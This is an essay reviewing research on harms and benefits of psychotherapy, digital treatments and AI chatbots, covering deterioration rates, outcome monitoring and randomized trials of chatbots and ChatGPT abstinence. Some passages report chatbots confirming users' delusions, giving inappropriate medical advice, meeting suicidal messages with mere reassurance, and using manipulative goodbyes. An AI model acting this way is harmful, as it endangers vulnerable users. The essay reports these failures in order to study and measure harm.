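Individual therapy trials are nearly always too small to detect harm, so researchers combine the original records of participants from many trials. Alexander Rozental, Kristoffer Magnusson and colleagues published the best-known analysis of this kind for internet treatments in 2017, using the same 29 trials as the later study of non-response. The Hospitalist reported that, among the 2,866 people in the analysis, who had anxiety, depression and other problems, reliable deterioration occurred in 5.8% of those who received treatment and 17.4% of those on waiting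 lists.

Two similar analyses covered only depression. Karyotaki and colleagues studied programmes that people follow without a therapist. In *Does Internet-based guided self-help for depression cause harm?* (2016), Ebert and colleagues studied programmes with some human guidance.

| Treatment | People or trials | Reliably worse with treatment | Reliably worse in control group |
|---|---|---|---|
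| Internet CBT for various problems (Rozental and colleagues, 2017) | 2,866 people | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| Self-guided internet CBT for depression (Karyotaki and colleagues) | 3,805 people | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| Guided internet self-help for depression (Ebert and colleagues) | 2,079 people | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| Therapy for depression in young people (Cuijpers and colleagues) | 38 trials | 6% | 13% |

The treated groups did better in all four analyses. But many of the control groups were waiting lists, and being on one may harm people if it discourages them or leads them to put off seeking other help. Some people who got worse may also have left the studies before their decline was recorded. In the trials that Karyotaki and colleagues pooled, 28% of the treated group and 22% of the control group did not complete the final depression questionnaire. The researchers estimated the missing scores statistically,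 which works only if the information they had was enough to predict how those people were doing.

A treatment can also harm some people while lowering the overall rate of deterioration. Suppose 91 out of 1,000 people would get worse without a programme. The programme might prevent 53 of those cases but make 20 other people worse, for a total of 58. The rates with and without the programme would then match those Karyotaki and colleagues found.

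To look for such people, researchers check whether the treatment is riskier for some groups than for others. Karyotaki and colleagues found no characteristic that clearly affected the risk. In Rozental's analysis, people who were younger, single or without a university degree were more likely to deteriorate during treatment. He suggested that they might do better in face-to-face treatment, since internet programmes involve a lot of reading and independent work. Using a chatbot involves less reading, so the same people may not be at risk from AI.

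### Asking people about side effects

Symptom scores miss harms such as a quarrel with a spouse over the therapy, so researchers have also written questionnaires about side effects. The Negative Effects Questionnaire (NEQ) has 32 items on problems such as new symptoms, hopelessness, shame about having treatment, and dependence on the treatment or the therapist. People mark whether each problem occurred, how badly it affected them, and whether they think the treatment or something else caused it.

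The Inventory for the Assessment of Negative Effects of Psychotherapy (INEP) focuses more on life outside therapy. Its items cover whether relationships with a partner, family or friends have worsened, whether clients feel dependent on the therapist, and whether they find it hard to make important decisions alone. Here too, clients indicate whether a change was due to the therapy.

Therapists rather than clients fill in Linden's UE-ATR checklist (unwanted events and adverse treatment reactions). They first note anything unwanted, including strain in the client's family or at work, and then rate how likely it is that the therapy caused it. An exceptionally good relationship with the therapist counts as a possible sign of dependence on this checklist, though it would score high on an alliance questionnaire.

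The share of people who report side effects depends on what researchers count as a side effect. *Treatment Without Cost?*, a 2025 trial of an internet treatment for depression, cites one study in which 8% of participants reported negative effects. It also cites a study of a self-help programme for habits such as skin picking, in which 52% complained of a lack of positive goals and 49% said the programme had not addressed their personal problems. These complaints are reasonable, but closer to disappointment than to injury. An overall rate of side effects is hard to interpret without a list of what people reported and how serious it was.

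All three instruments require somebody to judge what caused a harm. People are poor at this for the same reason that the new mothers could not tell whether their debriefing had helped. A client whose marriage gets worse during therapy may wrongly blame the therapy, or she may blame her husband to protect a therapist she likes. A user devoted to her AI companion might also make excuses for it.

A control group lets researchers detect harm without anyone having to judge what caused each event. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* reports a trial in which people recorded any physical illness, mental health problem or stressful event, whatever they thought had caused it. Of 322 people with the app, 37.0% reported at least one, compared with 38.3% of 209 people in the control group. The app group's rate would look alarming without the control group's.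 But both rates include common infections and stress at work, which could hide a small increase in a more specific problem. Researchers should compare each type of event separately, and use people's own explanations mainly as clues to how a harm might arise.

### Routine outcome monitoring

Clinics can regularly check whether a client is recovering as expected, even though they can't give every client a control group. In *routine outcome monitoring*, clients fill in a short questionnaire before each session, and a computer warns the therapist if a client is doing unusually badly. Therapists may feel they don't need this monitoring. *Do we know when our clients get worse?* reports that, when researchers ask, therapists commonly say they know when their clients are worse.

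*A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (Hannan, Lambert and colleagues, 2005) reports a study in which 40 therapists, half trainees and half experienced professionals, predicted after every session for three weeks whether the client would finish therapy worse than at the start. They knew that about 8% of clients usually do. Of 550 clients, 40 deteriorated. By Lambert's account, the therapists predicted deterioration for only three clients, and the one correct prediction came from a trainee.

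A computer did much better using the clients' own questionnaires. Hannan and colleagues report that it identified 85% of the deteriorating clients by their third session and all of them by the end of therapy. Lambert's later account says it identified 36 out of 40. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the therapists, because someone who has to answer yes or no about an event with an 8% chance will usually be right to answer no, and asking for probabilities would have been a better test. But the therapists also misjudged how clients were already doing. Among clients whose questionnaires showed more symptoms than when they started, therapists considered nearly 40% improved.

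Lambert offers several explanations for this. Therapists tend to be optimistic, rarely find out how accurate they were, and can't review a client's whole life in every session. Clients also hide negative reactions from their therapists. This last explanation also applies to AI, since a model given only the conversation has no information about what the user leaves out.

The computer relies on *expected-recovery curves*. To make them, researchers group thousands of past clients by how distressed they were at the start, then plot how each group's scores changed from session to session. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clients who start at 80 on the OQ-45 usually reach about 72 by the fourth session, and only one in ten scores above 90. A new client who also started at 80 but scores 94 at the fourth session would trigger an alert. Because the computer compares a client with similar people,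 not just with her own starting score, she can also trigger an alert by failing to improve when most others would have.

Most alerts aren't followed by a bad outcome. Between 20% and 40% of clients go off track at some point, according to Lambert, while only about 8% finish therapy reliably worse. An alert is therefore a reason to look into what is happening, but only weak evidence that the treatment should stop.

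In some of the trials, clients who were off track also filled in a 40-item questionnaire about the alliance, their motivation, their social support and recent life events. Lambert describes a student who kept asking her older therapist for his opinion of wedding dresses. He thought she was avoiding talking about her fears about marriage. After an alert, her answers showed that she lacked social support, and he realised that her mother was using every conversation about the wedding to criticise the groom. He suggested a session with her parents.

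Lambert lists 12 trials of feedback to therapists, most with positive results. In a combined analysis of the first six, all from his own group, 20.1% of off-track clients deteriorated under usual care, compared with 5.5% of those whose therapists received both alerts and the extra questionnaire. The rates of good outcomes were 22.3% and 55.5%. Clients who were already making steady progress gained little from the feedback. Lambert is a partner in the company that sells the system, and five of the six studies took place at one university counselling centre.

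Later reviews found much smaller effects. In 2016 a Cochrane review by Tony Kendrick and colleagues pooled 17 studies of routine monitoring and found no clear difference in symptoms overall. In 2021 Kim de Jong and colleagues pooled 58 studies of feedback and found an average improvement of 0.15 SD. The Chilean trial of 547 patients found no overall benefit from feedback, which suggests that the early results don't apply everywhere. The evidence that questionnaires detect deterioration better than therapists do is much stronger than the evidence that alerting therapists prevents it.

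### How often chatbot trials look for harm

Most trials of mental health chatbots do not look for harm systematically. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of chatbots built for mental health, found in searches up to July 2025. Only two studies had a formal process for monitoring adverse events. None defined adverse events or used a validated instrument for harms specific to generative AI.

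Both studies with formal monitoring found problems. A trial of a generative version of Woebot recorded four instances of undesired behaviour, including a message that approved of being hungover. In the Therabot trial, staff had to step in 13 times, for example after the chatbot gave inappropriate medical advice. In another study, a chatbot called HopeBot responded to simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care. Counting these chatbot failures doesn't show whether any user's life got worse.

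Reviews that included older digital treatments found similar gaps. In *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, 12 of the 37 studies of programmes for young people explained how they assessed adverse events. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* found no serious adverse event that researchers had directly attributed to a chatbot, but many of the studies it reviewed didn't report on adverse events.

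Even a careful trial that records no serious adverse events can rule out only fairly common ones. By a standard rule of thumb, if none of *n* people has an event, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. The trial of the CBT app recorded no serious adverse events among its 322 users, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.9%, or over 9,000 people in a million similar users. Five of the studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed also excluded those at greatest risk, people with suicidal thoughts, whereas anyone can open a companion app.

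### Monitoring the users of AI products

Much of routine outcome monitoring could carry over to AI. A company could ask willing users to complete a short questionnaire about their lives before they start and every few weeks afterwards, and use reliable change to identify who is getting worse. With millions of users, it could also estimate expected curves far more precisely than any clinic. But curves from therapy clients would be wrong for people who are not seeking treatment. Curves from other users of the same product would also be misleading, because if all of them slowly became lonelier, each would look normal. The expected curves should come from similar people who don't use the product.

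Someone also has to act on an alert. In therapy the therapist does this, but most AI products have nobody in that role. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a small trial in which the conversations of 8% of participants triggered automatic safety alerts. A clinician reviewed every alert, and none was serious enough to require a phone call. Reviewing every alert seems workable in a small trial, but the researchers had excluded people with suicidal thinking. Alerts based on worrying messages could also miss a user who chats cheerfully every night while his life outside the app gets worse.

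Monitoring can itself cause harm. *Remote Measurement-Based Care Interventions for Mental Health*, a 2026 meta-analysis, notes that tracking symptoms can make people anxious about giving wrong answers, guilty about missing a day, or more aware of being ill. Researchers seldom check for these effects. Of the 77 studies in *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment*, only three measured adverse events with a validated instrument. A few questions every two weeks would probably be safer than a long questionnaire every night.

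The questionnaires would also need new items, because nobody designed them for a helper that is available at any hour and rarely disagrees. Reports from people who believe AI harmed them or someone close to them are the best guide to what the new items should cover. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 such reports from an online survey. Many described delusional beliefs, chatbots that seemed to confirm them, very heavy use, and damage to work and relationships. People chose to take part because of the harm, so the survey can't show how common such cases are or whether the chatbot caused them.

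Nobody has yet validated the suggested questions in the following table. Everyone in a trial, including the control group, would answer the questions in the second column, so that researchers could compare the groups without relying on anyone's opinion about what caused any harm.

| Possible harm | Question for everyone | Further check for AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sleep | On how many of the past 14 nights did you sleep less than six hours? | On how many of those nights did you stay up talking to the AI? |
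| Withdrawal from people | How often did you turn down or put off seeing someone? | How often was this to spend time with the AI? |
| Reinforced delusions | Have you become certain of something important that people close to you think is untrue? | With permission, readers check how the AI responded to the belief |
| Distress at changes to the product | Has a source of support changed or disappeared? How upset were you, and for how long? | Compare mood before and after each update or loss of access |

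The question about delusions is indirect because a person with a delusion doesn't think the belief is false, and would sincerely deny that the AI had reinforced one. A relative's report would help, and reading conversations can too, but automatic searches make mistakes. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) warns that software used to count crisis conversations can miss euphemisms for suicide, and recommends checking its results by hand. It also recommends that companies share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which a user's behaviour was worrying but no one reported harm. Researchers could use those cases to find out which early signs come before serious harm and which usually pass.

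## Trials that give people an AI or take it away

Researchers can use reports of harm to decide what to look for, but they need a comparison group to learn how users would have been without the AI. Several teams have randomly assigned people to use a chatbot or do something else. In 2026, another team paid regular ChatGPT users to go without it for two weeks. The results seem to conflict, partly because each team compared AI with something different.

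### What each comparison can show

If people who use a chatbot for a month become less lonely than people who don't, the conversations may have helped. But the users may also have benefited from a new daily routine, from expecting to feel better, or from knowing that researchers were interested in them. What the control group did determines whether a trial can separate these influences.

*Selecting and describing control conditions in mobile health randomized controlled trials* (Goldberg, Sun and colleagues, 2023) sorts the control groups in trials of health apps into 11 types and grades them in five classes. The weakest comparison is no treatment, which includes a waiting list. It can show that people improved more with the app than they would have over time without it, but not that the app's content was responsible. Comparing the app with another activity of similar length removes some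 of the effects of routine and attention, and comparing it with an established treatment is a harder test still. Comparing two versions of an app that differ in one feature gives strong evidence about that feature only.

The choice of control group may matter more for chatbots than for other apps. Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, point out that fluent and apparently caring replies raise people's expectations and hold their attention. A trial may exaggerate the chatbot's benefit if the control group gets something dull, or fail to show a real benefit if the control group gets something that also helps. There is no equivalent of a sugar pill, because people know whether they have been talking to a chatbot.

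### Two apps against a waiting list

The strongest results in favour of AI come from Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to deliver a form of CBT. Michael Heinz and colleagues published a trial of it in 2025. They recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. All had depression, generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted the Therabot group to talk to it every day for four weeks, and they could then use it as they liked for four more.

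*GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, the National Elf Service's independent review of the trial, reports the changes in scores on the PHQ-9 depression scale.

| Average fall in depression (PHQ-9, 0 to 27) | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

People on the waiting list also improved, more than 40% as much as the Therabot group at four weeks and more than half as much at eight. A company that reported only its own users' progress would therefore have overstated the benefit roughly twofold. Heinz and colleagues note that a fall of five points counts as clinically meaningful. The average Therabot user's score fell by more than that, but the fall was only 3.5 points greater than the waiting list's average. The effects on anxiety and on worries about weight were large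 at four weeks (0.84 and 0.82 SD) and somewhat smaller at eight (0.79 and 0.63 SD).

Participants sent an average of 260 messages and rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as outpatients in psychotherapy do. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) adds that people felt they could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental health professional. Participants also improved, but this doesn't show that the alliance caused the improvement, because everyone in the Therabot group also received the CBT exercises.

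Staff also read every message after Therabot sent it. They corrected 13 inappropriate replies and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns. The trial therefore tested a chatbot under human supervision, which few users of a commercial app have. About 27% of participants were receiving other treatment at the time, and many were well educated and probably open to AI. But only seven people withdrew, which is unusually few for a trial of an app.

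Flourish is a wellbeing app for people who aren't ill. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks users how they feel, talks with them briefly, and suggests an exercise, such as writing down three good things or complimenting someone. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American institutions to six weeks with the app or to a waiting list. They asked students in the app group to use it at least two days a week, and 43% did so throughout the six weeks.

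By the sixth week, positive feelings such as calm were 0.33 SD higher in the app group. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but slightly more in the app group, which also gained in resilience and sense of belonging. Mindfulness and general flourishing stayed steady in the app group but declined in the waiting-list group. The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

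The evidence for these benefits is weaker than their number suggests. The groups' trends differed significantly on six outcomes, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the app had no effect.) The researchers tested eight measures of wellbeing, and none of these differences would remain significant after a standard correction for testing that many. Two authors work for the company that makes Flourish. A third, Julian De Freitas, who also led the audit of manipulative goodbyes in companion apps, advises the company and owns shares in it.

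Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that a waiting-list control group can't rule out the effects of simply taking part. They offer students' comments as further support: 58% of those who described the app mentioned better wellbeing unprompted. But the men of the Cambridge-Somerville study praised their counsellors too, and such comments can't replace a better control group. The trial does show that a chatbot designed to encourage people to connect with others doesn't necessarily make students lonelier over six weeks.

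### Therapy chatbots against ChatGPT and group therapy

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned adults to one of three groups for three weeks. One group had nine sessions with ChatMind, a chatbot that follows solution-focused therapy, in which the client looks for small practical steps forward. The second group, a strong comparison, had nine conversations with ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The third, a weak comparison, only filled in questionnaires. The analysis covered 147 people, none of them in psychiatric treatment.

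Depression scores fell 2.67 points more with ChatMind (0.47 SD) and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT (0.44 SD) than in the questionnaire group. The two chatbots differed by only 0.03 SD, which suggests that ChatMind's solution-focused design added little, though a trial this small could have missed a moderate difference. Without the ChatGPT group, the trial would have looked like evidence for solution-focused therapy by chatbot.

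Neither chatbot clearly improved anxiety, wellbeing or the extent to which depression disrupted people's lives. The improvements in depression were also smaller than the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues treat as the smallest important change. Therabot's advantage of 3.5 points would have just passed that threshold. Either 55 or 76 of the 147 people dropped out, as the paper gives two inconsistent counts. People who liked the idea of AI at the start were more likely to complete the final questionnaire, so the results over-represent them.

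Other trials with active comparisons also had mixed results. In the pilot trial *GenAI-DBT* (2026), 45 university students practised mindfulness with a specialised chatbot, a general chatbot or a static website. Students with the specialised chatbot kept up their practice in 71% of weeks, compared with 42% for the general chatbot and 53% for the website. The groups differed less on wellbeing questionnaires, so using engagement to measure benefit would have led to a stronger conclusion than the questionnaires support.

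ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a larger trial in which distressed university students who used an AI platform for 12 weeks ended with less anxiety than students in face-to-face group therapy. Group therapy is a demanding comparison, but it is not the same as individual therapy, and some anxious students may find a group hard to face. Students who reported a better alliance with the AI used it more, and through that use tended to improve more, but the researchers did not randomly assign the strength of the alliance. According to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, the investigators think such systems are best suited to early help or to use alongside other care.

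Results remain inconsistent when trials are pooled. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* combines ten studies of depression and finds an average improvement of 0.40 SD over control groups, though results vary widely between studies. Across eight studies of anxiety, the average improvement was close to zero (0.03 SD, interval from 0.15 better to 0.09 worse). A therapy chatbot can probably relieve mild or moderate depression for some weeks. The evidence on anxiety is mixed, and these trials were not designed to measure effects on people's relationships.

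### A companion against word games, a diary and a stranger

Two trials gave people a friendly chatbot with no treatment programme. This is closer to the situation of most people who have an ongoing relationship with an AI, since they aren't following a course of therapy.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing the *New York Times* word games. Participants sent in screenshots as proof. Word games are a good comparison because they are also a solitary activity with words on a screen, and both products offer small rewards for coming back. The 155 people who finished took part on an average of 6.6 days a week.

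After three weeks, the Replika users and the people who played word games showed no detectable difference in loneliness or in social health, a measure of how connected people feel to others and how satisfied they are with their relationships. The Replika users wanted company and support more after one and two weeks, but not after three. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. Apparently, people paid to talk to a companion in a study don't always get attached to it.

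The more human qualities participants in the trial saw in Replika, the more they believed that talking to it had improved their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.71 by the last day). But participants who saw more human qualities in it did not score detectably higher on the social health scale. Either the scale missed a real improvement, or these participants overestimated how much Replika had helped them.

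The trial found no difference between the groups, but it could have missed a small one. With about 78 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.45 SD, and smaller effects were less likely to be detected. It would almost certainly have missed a companion making people 0.1 SD more or less lonely. Both groups also had a daily task, so both activities might have helped a little, or neither might have helped.

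Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, compared texting with a chatbot to texting with a person. They recruited 296 students in their first term at university, when many are lonely, and randomly assigned them to one of three daily activities for two weeks. One group texted with Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to be an ideal supportive friend. Another texted with a randomly chosen first-year student they didn't know. The last group wrote a one-sentence diary entry. All three groups used the messaging app Discord.

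Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam, the chatbot, did no better than the diary. Li's (2025) thesis on the same trial, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, confirms that the researchers registered their plans in advance, so they didn't choose an outcome afterward to make the chatbot look bad.

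The chatbot didn't reduce loneliness more than the diary did, and this result is more convincing because the diary was a weak comparison. Writing one sentence takes about a minute and nobody replies, so the students with Sam had more attention, more novelty and probably higher hopes, all of which should have favoured the chatbot.

UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students did feel less bad after chatting with Sam than after writing in the diary. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners. Someone who judged the conversations by how caring they sounded, or by the lift in mood afterwards, might well have recommended the chatbot.

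Li suggests that students benefited from being able to care for somebody in return. Students did respond in kind more often to a person than to Sam, but the researchers didn't test this explanation by varying how much support students could give. A simpler possibility is that a fellow student can become a friend, sit with you at lunch and introduce you to other people. Pairs of students were also the most likely to keep up the routine after the trial. The researchers point out that students are surrounded by potential friends, and that a chatbot might be more valuable to isolated people, including some of the elderly.

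### One form of ChatGPT against another

Some trials have compared different ways of using a chatbot, with no group that went without AI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) with a type of conversation (about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything the person liked).

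Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell very slightly across the groups over the month. Since everybody used ChatGPT, neither change can be attributed to it. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

The differences between the versions were small. After adjustment for daily time on ChatGPT, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely than those who typed (by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4) and slightly less dependent on the chatbot. People who discussed personal matters were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics (by 0.03), but less dependent.

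Even these small differences don't come purely from random assignment, because the analysis adjusted for daily use. The version people got affected how long they talked, with averages of 4.4 minutes a day for text and 6.2 for the expressive voice. Comparing people at equal use, such as six minutes a day, therefore compares unusually keen text users with typical voice users, a mismatch that random assignment was supposed to prevent.

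In the finding that drew most attention, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier and more dependent on it, with more signs of problematic use and less contact with other people. This held after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use. Participants had to talk for about five minutes and chose whether to continue, and their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28.

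Suppose a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week of a month-long study. By the end of the month he may be lonelier, see fewer people, and spend half an hour a night talking to ChatGPT. His loneliness score from the first day can't account for a break-up that came later, so in the data he would look just like someone whom ChatGPT had made lonely. To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to assign how much people use ChatGPT, for example by limiting them to 5, 15 or 30 minutes a day.

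Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after people had used the chatbot for a week, so the baseline includes any dependence that had already formed.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, also had the control group talk to an AI. They randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to one 20-minute conversation with ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. Most received advice about their health, career or relationships, while the control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of the people who had received advice said they had followed it, even on serious problems. Their wellbeing was lower than the control group's immediately after the conversation and no better than the control group's at the follow-up.

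In therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trust seems to help by getting people to do exercises that work. But people can trust an AI enough to follow its advice and still not benefit measurably. The trial tested only one conversation, which is a very small dose, and followed up too early for a change of career to show benefits. People whose AI had their personal details followed its advice slightly more often (78% against 74%) and reported higher wellbeing than those whose AI did not. An assistant that someone has used for two years might therefore help more than this trial suggests, or be more persuasive when it is wrong.

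### Two weeks without ChatGPT

All the trials described so far gave people a chatbot that the researchers had chosen, usually for a few minutes a day. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

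Few of these people used AI for company, so giving up ChatGPT mainly meant giving up a tool. When asked for their main use, 84% named productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection.

| Two weeks' abstinence compared with one day | Effect in SD | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
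| Loneliness, two weeks after the end | −0.16 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Contact with people in person | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No (p = 0.053) |
| Emotional state and general wellbeing | – | No |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | No |

A drop of 0.10 SD in loneliness would make someone of average loneliness less lonely than about 54% of people. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be about twice as large or close to zero. The estimate from two weeks later is larger, but it comes from fewer people and a different calculation, and the two intervals overlap, so it doesn't show that the benefit grew.

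The daily reports suggest how the change came about. People who had given up AI saw more people each day than the control group did, and the gap widened over the two weeks. They also spent more time socialising, and although this difference was not statistically significant when averaged over the period, it grew too. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues, where they would normally have asked ChatGPT. In these cases, using AI had replaced everyday conversations, which can continue after the original question is answered.

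But only 8% of the written responses explicitly mentioned turning to people for such help, and 42% described little or no change in social life. Others mentioned more free time or less time on their devices, which might result from a break from any absorbing app. Zhao and colleagues also found that people who socialised more after one week were less lonely at the end. Since nobody assigned people to socialise, that analysis can't establish whether socialising made them less lonely.

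### Who took part, who knew, and who left

The trial has three weaknesses that could affect its main result, and most of the other trials share them. One is that Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This excluded anyone who relied on AI too heavily to accept, presumably including people who would badly miss an AI companion. The result therefore applies to users who could give up ChatGPT fairly easily.

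Participants also knew which group they were in. Someone who has given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more connected to people, pay more attention to chats with neighbours, and so report feeling more connected. The control group's one-day break was meant to reduce this bias but can't have removed it. However, participants didn't report better moods, as they probably would have if they had been trying to please the researchers. In the waiting-list trials, the same bias would favour AI, because people who have just received an app hope it will work and people on the waiting list know they are missing out.

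By the end of the two weeks, 26% of the control group had left the trial, compared with 14% of the abstaining group, who stood to earn $80 for complying. If the control participants who left had been recovering from loneliness faster than those who stayed, the trial would overstate the benefit of abstaining. For the difference of 0.10 SD to vanish, those who left would need to have improved by roughly 0.4 SD more, which is a lot for two weeks. The researchers also reweighted the data to account for dropout and got similar estimates, so dropout alone probably doesn't explain the result.

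Of the participants assigned to abstain who finished the trial, 81% complied fully. The researchers kept the rest in the abstaining group for the analysis, which preserves the random assignment but probably makes the effect of abstaining look slightly smaller than it is. They also used a different main statistical method from the one they had registered, though they report that the original method gives similar results.

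### Why stopping is a better test of established use

A trial that gives people a chatbot can measure the effect of starting to use one. New users haven't yet built their days around it, and the researchers decide how much they use it and what for. A trial that takes a chatbot away from existing users tests the habit they already have. Someone who has used ChatGPT for two years, for example, may have stopped asking colleagues for help long ago. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while daily minutes of use made no difference. Participants weren't randomly assigned to adopt ChatGPT early or late, so this is only weak evidence that effects build up over time.

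As more people use AI, it also becomes harder to recruit trial participants who don't already use it, and those who remain will be increasingly unusual.

Taking an AI away doesn't always undo the effects of using it, however, and can have effects of its own. If the woman who moved to a new city confided in her assistant for two years while her colleagues gradually stopped inviting her out, two weeks without it wouldn't bring the invitations back, so a short trial would understate how much the two years had harmed her. A man who loses a companion he talks to every night may be miserable for two weeks, which would make the companion look beneficial even if he would be better off without it a few months later. Researchers have to keep measuring until the disruption has passed, as Zhao and colleagues began to do with their follow-up.

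A withdrawal trial can help someone who already uses AI decide whether to take a break, while a trial like Guingrich and Graziano's would be more useful to someone deciding whether to download a companion for the first time.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Compared with | People and length | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | 210 adults with symptoms, 8 weeks | Less depression, anxiety and worry about weight | Staff supervised the chatbot; no active control |
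| Cachia and colleagues (Flourish) | Waiting list | 486 students, 6 weeks | More positive feelings, slightly less loneliness; no effect on depression | Many outcomes, weak p-values, company ties |
| Kuta and colleagues (ChatMind) | ChatGPT, or questionnaires only | 147 adults, 3 weeks | Both chatbots reduced depression about equally | High dropout |
| Guingrich and Graziano (Replika) | Word games | 183 adults, 3 weeks | No difference in loneliness or social health | Could detect only moderate effects |
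| Li and colleagues (Sam) | A student peer, or a diary | 296 new students, 2 weeks | Only texting a peer reduced loneliness | Students have many chances to make friends |
| Fang and colleagues (ChatGPT) | Other versions of ChatGPT | 981 adults, 4 weeks | Small differences between versions; heavy users fared worse | No group without AI; amount of use not assigned |
| Luettgau and colleagues (GPT-4o) | AI chat about hobbies | 2,302 adults, one conversation | Most followed the advice; no lasting gain in wellbeing | Very small dose |
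| Zhao and colleagues (ChatGPT) | One day's abstinence | 625 regular users, 2 weeks | Giving up AI slightly reduced loneliness | Excluded people unwilling to stop |

The benefit a trial finds depends a good deal on its control group. In a single trial by Kuta and colleagues, ChatMind looked useful compared with a questionnaire but unremarkable compared with ChatGPT. No trial has yet tested Therabot or Flourish against a control as demanding as a general chatbot or a fellow student, and their advantage would probably shrink in such a trial.

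A product's purpose seems to matter too, but perhaps less than why people talk to it. Therabot offers exercises for depression and Flourish suggests things to do with other people, whereas Replika and Sam offer company. That might explain why the first two did better. But when researchers asked people to talk to ordinary ChatGPT about their troubles three times a week, it reduced depression as much as a therapy chatbot did. People who use a companion to work on a problem may get some of the same benefit, even if it wasn't designed for that.

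People with more symptoms have more room to improve. Most of Therabot's users had a diagnosis and their depression fell substantially, while the students who used Flourish were mostly well and showed no change in depression. Loneliness also depends on what other company people have. A chatbot can add little for new students who live together in a hall of residence, but it might do more for someone who lives alone.

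These outcomes change at different speeds. Mood can improve within one conversation, as it did with Sam, and Kirk and colleagues found a similar short-lived improvement from an AI that sought a relationship. Symptoms of depression can change in weeks. Friendships take months to form or lapse, but the longest of these trials lasted 12 weeks. The trials were therefore most likely to detect quick benefits and would probably have missed any slow loss of human company.

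None of these trials took an AI companion away from people who had come to rely on it. The evidence on those users comes from surveys such as *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed Character.AI users for about a year without assigning them to different conditions.

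## Studies that follow existing users

The longest trial described so far lasted 12 weeks, while many people have talked to the same AI for years. To study relationships of that length, researchers have to observe people who chose to start them. Some researchers survey users repeatedly, and others compare what people write before and after they start using an AI companion, or search conversations for signs of attachment. These studies cover more time than any trial, and they include people who would refuse to give up their AI for $40 a week. But people who choose an AI companion already differ from people who don't, and researchers can adjust for only some of the differences.

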